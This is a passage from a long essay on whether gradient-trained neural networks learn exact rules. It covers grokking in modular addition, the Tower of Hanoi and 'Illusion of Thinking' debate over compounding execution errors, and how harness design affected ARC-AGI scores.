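The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. Nanda and colleagues found that it first memorised the training pairs, then built up the waves alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy jumped during this last stage, which came from weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Without such a penalty, their networks did not grok.

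This is a counterexample to the argument that a network that has stored a table has no gradient leading it towards the rule. That argument covers only the gradient of the training error. Weight decay adds another gradient, which remains when the error is close to zero, and here it moved the network from the table to the rule.

### How smooth training could settle on discrete values

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, propose a general theory of how continuous training can produce discrete structure. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns operations such as modular addition, with its weights written as mixtures of waves. The error then depends only on certain products of three weights, each averaged over all the units. One way to minimize the error is for each average to equal 1 if its three weights belong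 to the same wave, and 0 otherwise. Such a solution can be described by a list of 1s and 0s, even though the weights are continuous.

Their central theorem states that, under certain conditions, each average ρ moves towards its own target without interference from the others:

dρ/dt = −C(t) × ∂L/∂ρ

Here L is the loss and C(t) is a positive number that may change over time. If C is constant and the average's target is 1, then ρ = 1 − e^(−Ct). With C = 1, ρ is 0.63 at time 1 and 0.993 at time 5, so it approaches the discrete value smoothly.

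The conditions are far from ordinary training. The theory assumes infinitely many units, infinitely small steps and weights that start at Gaussian random values. In the example, the loss also covers every possible sum, so the theory doesn't explain how a network generalises from 30% of them. The strongest condition is that training treats all directions in weight space alike, so that rotating or reflecting the weights rotates or reflects the updates in the same way. Wang and Wang acknowledge that this doesn't hold by default, but suggest that a suitable architecture could enforce it.

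As stated, this condition also conflicts with the result. Reflections include flipping the sign of every weight, so weights that start symmetric around zero would stay symmetric. Every product of three weights would then be canceled by an equal product of the opposite sign, so the average product would stay at 0 and never reach 1. The theorem therefore does not explain how real networks learn the method, though the idea that separate quantities settle on 0 or 1 may still hold in a corrected version.

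He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give an account closer to real training. They trained a network with 512 units on addition modulo 23. Each unit ended up with a single wave, and together the units covered all 11 possible waves. For a simplified version with squared activations, they proved that the wave that starts out strongest and best aligned between a unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others in that unit. Continuous training can therefore turn a small random advantage into a discrete choice.

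### The same picture from disordered parts

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient training usually produces disorganized internal representations, even when the network's output is right. In what they call a fractured entangled representation, the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and concepts that should be separate interfere with each other.

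Their main evidence is a comparison between picture-drawing networks that people evolved and networks trained by SGD to draw the same pictures. The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures to breed without aiming at a fixed target. In the evolved network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight opens or closes the mouth. In an SGD-trained network with the same architecture, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any one weight distorts the skull.

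The cause may be the fixed target rather than the gradients. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution aimed at a given Picbreeder image also produced bloated networks, with more units and connections than the originals. They also stress that other uses of SGD might avoid the problem. Dropping gradient descent doesn't guarantee a well-organized network either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports an experiment in which vision-language models replaced human visitors. The network behind one resulting skull image was less fractured than an SGD-trained one, but it had no separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth.

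For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but failed in all three trials with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it had learned one general way of counting or that its separate ways covered more cases. Studies of networks' internals provide stronger evidence. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, some of which apply only within a certain range. Other researchers found that an Othello network tracked the board with rules about particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

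These findings are compatible with those of McCoy and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, who studied how networks store information, while the narrow rules describe how networks use it. A network can represent the board, or a sum, in an orderly way and still update that representation with many special-case rules.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) use the function |x| to show that this kind of disorder can make later learning harder. Two ReLU units can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network built this way by hand can have a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. Networks trained from scratch may fit the same values on an interval, but they are usually wrong outside it and have no such weight. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained both kinds of network towards a new slope and back, using only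 positive inputs, and then tested them on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less, but gradient descent damaged even their orderly structure when the new slope was too far from the old one.

Changing the loss can make gradient-trained networks more orderly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal states, and penalised the main network when its states were hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, networks that drew Picbreeder images developed visibly more regular parts. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the penalty and weight decay grokked in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone, not counting the training of the second network. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large language models.

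## The Tower of Hanoi and long procedures

A model that has learned an exact method must still carry it out, sometimes over thousands of steps. The most debated test of this ability is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

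To solve the puzzle with n disks, we move the n − 1 smaller disks to the second peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2^n − 1.

A simpler rule produces the same moves without recursion. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, returning to the first peg after the last. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. A player who follows this rule needs to know only which disk is on top of each peg and whether the smallest disk has just moved. Extra disks make the solution longer but don't make any single move harder.

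### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of earlier moves, and never recovers from a mistake. It then completes s moves correctly with probability p^s. The table gives this probability for three error rates.

| Disks | Moves | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
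| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4% |

If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 moves, its success rate falls from 77% at 8 disks to 2% at 12. A constant error rate would therefore cause a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, a model could make only about 7 mistakes per 10 million moves.

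Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task a model can complete with a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. The last improvement would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. On the Tower of Hanoi, ten times as many moves allows only about three more disks, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

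### Apple's four puzzles

The debate began in June 2025 with a study from Apple, which its authors later revised. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "thinking" models, which use reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before the answer. They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and check every move with a simulator. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

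- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

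The thinking models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without thinking.

On the easiest puzzles, the versions without thinking did at least as well as those with it and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 disks. In the other puzzles, accuracy collapsed at sizes that require far fewer moves. River Crossing with three pairs needs only 11, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour needs 24.

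Two other findings seemed to point to a deeper problem than accumulated errors. As the puzzles got harder, the models' chains of thought grew longer at first, then shortened near the point of collapse, although most of the token budget was unused. The models also failed at about the same puzzle sizes with an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt as without it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

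### Which objections hold up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It first argues that the models ran into output length limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks but not 13. This objection is valid for the largest puzzles, and the revised Apple study dropped those with more than 12 disks. But it does not explain a collapse at 8 or 9 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens.

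Lawsen concedes that the collapse came before the limit, but suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will get too long. One model wrote that it would leave out the rest for this reason. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With 8 disks, for example, the first error typically came around moves 40 to 50 of 255.

Splitting up the answer did not help much either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks upward.

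Lawsen's second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original study counted the models as failing these puzzles. The revised version leaves them out and points out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because repeating one pattern solves it. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs get across in 197 crossings. A boat for three has no room for two pairs, so the player must search for a safe order.

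Compounding error can't explain why the models Apple tested failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Some models solved over half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves. If errors were independent, a model would need to get at least 99.3% of moves right to do this, and at that rate it would complete 11 moves about 93% of the time. River Crossing therefore mainly tests whether a model can find the right moves, while the Tower of Hanoi tests whether it can carry out many easy ones.

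Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test reasoning, not access to tools. The programs show that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves, because the computer running the program works out all 32,767 moves.

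To test the objection that a long answer is bound to contain an unlucky choice because language models choose each token partly at random, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token. It then collapsed at 8 disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling, so random sampling was not the main cause. Compounding error is still possible, because the most likely token can be a wrong move in some positions. Early first mistakes don't rule it out either. With an error rate of 2% per move, half of all first mistakes would come within the first 35 moves, however long the puzzle.

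The experiment with supplied algorithms shows less than it first appears to. Models that can already program the solution have little to gain from reading it, as we would expect if execution is the difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues added Checker Jumping because its method is less familiar, but a model that follows their pseudocode for it still has to search through possible moves and backtrack from dead ends.

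The shortening chains of thought are harder to dismiss. A constant error rate does not predict them, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop when Gemini answered in stages. If models track positions less reliably when they write less, their error rate per move would rise as the puzzles get longer.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler task to measure execution alone, without requiring the model to plan or to recall anything from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

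Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best Qwen or Gemma model tested, which has 32 billion weights, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on.

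To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with over 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect, so length alone was not a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and making the model larger did not remove it. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

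Versions of Qwen with thinking did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to answer correctly rather than to continue the text. Another is that they worked out each turn without seeing their earlier chains of thought. Removing the history also helped models without thinking, which supports the second explanation but does not exclude the first. Either way, gradient descent does not inevitably produce self-conditioning, since it trained both kinds of model.

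Self-conditioning may also explain a puzzling result in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved disks one at a time, while a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. Each prompt included all their previous moves, so once a model started to loop, the prompt contained a pattern it could continue. However, the researchers ran each condition only once and did not test self-conditioning directly.

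Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without a chain of thought. With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. A Hanoi solution is a stricter test because each move depends on the position after the previous one, whereas a model can add numbers in any order or in groups.

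### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks. The system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small non-reasoning model. In each call, the model produced a single move and the resulting position. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. A program passed the new position to the next call.

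The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, so it would almost certainly have failed without some form of error correction. For each move, the program collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999, voting selects the wrong answer about once in a million moves for k = 2, and once in a billion for k = 3. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer procedures would need few extra votes per move.

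Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. The program therefore discarded answers in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. One move still took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. The error rate per move did not rise noticeably with the number of disks, which suggests that the later moves of a long solution are no harder when the model doesn't have to read through the earlier ones.

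People supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, while the program stored the position and counted the votes. The model still computed every move. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. The models in the study by Su and colleagues also moved one disk at a time, but they received the full history and had no voting or supplied strategy.

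### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting lowers accuracy if the right answer has a probability below one half. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with k = 3, and less with a larger k. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this happens in Checker Jumping, even when the prompt contains the best strategy. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

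These hard steps can make a shorter puzzle harder than a longer one. Taking one move at a time with voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour, which take 288 moves, but none with 15, which take 255. If every move had the same error rate, it would have solved the shorter puzzles more often. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they are not simply the hardest positions in the game.

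Pushkin and Abbé propose a method in which the program accepts a move at once if several independent answers agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before, and the program takes a vote on the current move, where these sequences overlap. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The model's weights did not change, so it could already find the right move but did not do so reliably when given only one position.

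### Tests of newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. A program checked every answer against the rules. All the models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still did well at the fourth level. The models ranked differently on other puzzles. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, and was the strongest at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved Sudoku at the easiest level, and none solved it at a harder level.

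Utsho and colleagues expected algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and took an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. This test cannot distinguish the two on long procedures. By their own formula, the success rate is p, the chance of getting each move right, raised to the number of moves. That rate falls abruptly even if the model follows the right algorithm and only rarely slips. Failures on Sudoku are better evidence of a different weakness, because Sudoku requires satisfying many overlapping constraints at once.

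More recent tests use long computer tasks instead of puzzles. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026), the best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13 of 46 tasks, where completing a task meant earning at least 95% of the available credit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7. Grok 4.5 earned about half of the available credit on average, so models often made progress without finishing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), which tested 15 models on 77 tasks, also found that many runs kept improving but never fully passed. It concludes that models have trouble with individual steps, with sustaining their work, and with turning partial solutions into complete ones. But models in these tests must also decide what to do, so a low score cannot be attributed to poor execution alone.

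Arithmetic gives a cleaner measure of late-2026 models. In Mohsenvand's test, the strongest models correctly solved 20-digit multiplications that each require 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method.

### Execution, with some help from the test

The models' performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed mainly because they made mistakes carrying out the method. They could state the method and follow it for dozens of moves, and a weaker model completed a million moves when a program caught its errors. Other failures came from the test design, because some River Crossing puzzles were impossible and some Hanoi solutions were too long for the token budget. The models failed on short, solvable River Crossing puzzles because they could not find a safe sequence of moves.

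Training still determines how often a model makes mistakes, whether it copies them, and which positions it regularly gets wrong. But the models behind the improvement from about 100 additions to over 2,000 all learned by gradient descent, so the lengths at which the 2025 models failed are not a fundamental limit. Any solver with a constant error rate above zero, including a person with pencil and paper, will probably fail if the procedure is long enough and nobody checks the steps.

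## ARC-AGI: abstract puzzles with unseen rules

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, measures how well a solver can work out a rule it has not seen before, whereas the Tower of Hanoi measures how reliably a model carries out a known method. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has two attempts to draw the result of applying the same rule.

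In a simple made-up puzzle of this kind, each input grid contains blue shapes on a black background. In the output grid, every shape that encloses a hole has turned red. A solver might guess from the first pair that large shapes turn red, but would have to drop this idea if the second pair contained a large solid shape that stayed blue. The test grid has shapes of new sizes in new places.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the rules use only concepts that children have before about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test of the original version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, puts more weight on composition, for example by requiring several rules in sequence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*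 (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### Curves and programs

Chollet argues that gradient descent fits a curve in a high-dimensional space to the training examples, and that the trained network answers a new question by reading a value off that curve. This works well between known examples but gives no reason to expect the right answer for a rule unlike any in training. On this view, language models that answer directly are limited to memorisation and what *ARC-AGI-3* calls "interpolative retrieval".

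A rule such as "shapes with a hole turn red" is more like a short program that applies to any grid, however different from the examples. Like a hidden parity, it has no halfway versions that small adjustments could improve. The natural way to find such a program is to propose complete candidates and test each on the example pairs. Chollet therefore favours systems that combine deep learning, for quick pattern recognition, with symbolic methods, for building a solution to each new problem, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes.

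He predicted that larger models and more data would not close the gap, and for five years he was right. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%. By comparison, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 75.7% on private ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public training puzzles. Chollet wrote that o3 showed a "novel task adaptation ability" that earlier GPT models lacked, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

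Chollet kept the argument about curves but narrowed it to models without test-time adaptation, which do not adjust to a problem while working on it. He and his colleagues interpret a chain of thought as a natural-language program that the model writes for the puzzle in front of it, which explains how o3 could succeed where GPT-4o failed. But gradient-based training produced the model that writes these programs, so the remaining limit applies to answering in a single pass and no longer to what models can learn through gradient descent.

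### From 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

Scores fell back on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, Chollet and others reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 solved 3% of them. The table shows later results. The commercial models had no code tools and returned an answer grid directly. The competition entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access, which ruled out the largest models.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
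|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Model alone |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% | Offline, $0.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Model alone, $2.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54% | About $30 per puzzle |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Model alone |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Model alone |
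| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% | Offline, open source |

The figures for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025), and those for the commercial models of 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize is the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests and the yearly competition. It tests commercial models and competition entries on different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

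ARC Prize released the 2026 competition results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for a grand prize unclaimed since 2024. The winning score was almost four times the previous year's, under similar restrictions, so scale at the largest companies can't fully explain the progress.

### What raised the scores

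Written reasoning was the largest change for the commercial models. Models that write more can test an idea against the example pairs and try another if it fails on one of them. Longer reasoning is not always necessary, however. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while its Deep Think version used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

Most of the best competition entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training. The network trains briefly on the new puzzle's example pairs, often with variants of them, and then predicts the answer. Test-time training applies gradient descent in the situation where Chollet expected a fitted curve to fail. It raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. NVARC used it a year later with a 4-billion-weight network that had also trained on many synthetic puzzles.

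CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, uses no earlier training. Its network has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values and train on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. The loss rewards a short description of the puzzle. A table of the example grids would take more information to write down than a rule that generates them, so this loss steers gradient descent toward the rule, much as weight decay did in modular addition. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

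These scores are low, but the network had seen no other puzzles to interpolate between. In each puzzle it solved, gradient descent found an unfamiliar rule from about three examples, without searching through separate programs. The network's designers did help by building symmetries of the puzzles into it.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and internal notes stored as numbers. In each round it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then revises the draft. It can do up to 16 rounds with the same weights, so a small network can carry out a long computation. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

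The recursion may matter less than the training on the test puzzles' own examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including the test puzzles, and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Small networks have kept improving. In the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than NVARC scored the year before.

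Other systems have a language model write candidate programs, run them on the example pairs, and return the errors to the model for another attempt. Poetiq's software, which refines a model's answers in a similar loop, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% at almost 40 times the cost. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 competition system in which several copies of an open model write and test programs separately, and another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its design is close to the combination Chollet had called for, in which a network proposes programs and an exact test rejects the wrong ones, though the network is still trained by gradient descent.

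### Did the models practise?

ARC Prize suspects that some of the progress came from training on a very large number of similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. A new puzzle would then usually be similar to one the model has practised. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

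Gemini 3 Deep Think must have learned the ARC format in training. ARC Prize gave it grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much its familiarity with the format helped.

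Practice on this scale would make the scores weaker evidence that models adapt to the unknown. It matters less for a claim about gradient training, since the models still solved hidden puzzles with rules they had not been given. Varied training data had a similar effect on SCAN and COGS. Chollet's remaining objection is about efficiency. People solve the puzzles without special preparation, and he and his colleagues hold that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, remains tied to what it knows.

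### A solver without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program-search system that uses no gradient descent. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. The search is evolutionary: it varies the more promising candidates and keeps the best results. Hand-written pattern detectors guide it towards likely ideas, and every step is in readable code.

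AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. The third-placed team in 2025 scored 12.64%, but on the private set. AlexNot needs 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC costs $0.20 per puzzle, about 5,700 times as much.

A symbolic search can find new rules from a few examples with very little computation, as Chollet's argument implies. However, AlexNot relies on hand-written basic concepts and detectors, and its accuracy is a small fraction of what trained models reached in 2026. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's network, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that the network missed. They see the result as support for hybrid systems and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

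### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The early levels are easy and introduce the basic mechanics, which later levels combine. ARC Prize made the hidden games deliberately different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

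The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap for unusually fast solutions. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level.

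At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The models must have failed to finish most levels, rather than just finishing them inefficiently, because a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would still score about 4%.

Scores then rose within months. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra's corresponding scores in November were 70.3% and 100%. Offline systems improved too, and Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on these games with 72.56%.

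### The same weights with and without memory

The two results for Astra come from different harnesses. A model plays a game through a long series of requests. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry notes of its choice from one request to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer offers. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

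OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every action, because the official harness deleted the reasoning behind its earlier moves. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When this material was kept or condensed instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

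Chollet accepted the comparison in part. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told critics that general settings available to every customer were fair, but a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it was not. An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

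Astra's results changed with its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, but mostly in the standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without its memory. ARC Prize normally reports single runs, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column may be due to chance.

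Both columns describe the same trained weights. The 37 points missing in the standard harness therefore aren't evidence that gradient descent failed to teach the model to discover rules, because the model discovers them when it can keep its earlier reasoning. The adapter stores and condenses text and hidden reasoning, but it contains no knowledge of the games and calculates no moves, so it doesn't do the discrete part of the work. Its role is similar to that of the program that recorded disk positions in the million-step Tower of Hanoi, though that program also counted votes.

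The gap does show a weakness in deciding what to write down. That weakness may come from training, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and the standard harness puts them in unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize maintains that a truly general system should cope with those conditions. The gap also varies between models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard result of the autumn, 81.2%.

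Astra's comparable score to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, about eight times as high. Many reports used Astra's 99.9% for this comparison instead, including TNW's own coverage, as it concedes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra was more expensive than the human testers, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

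### Symbols the model wrote for itself

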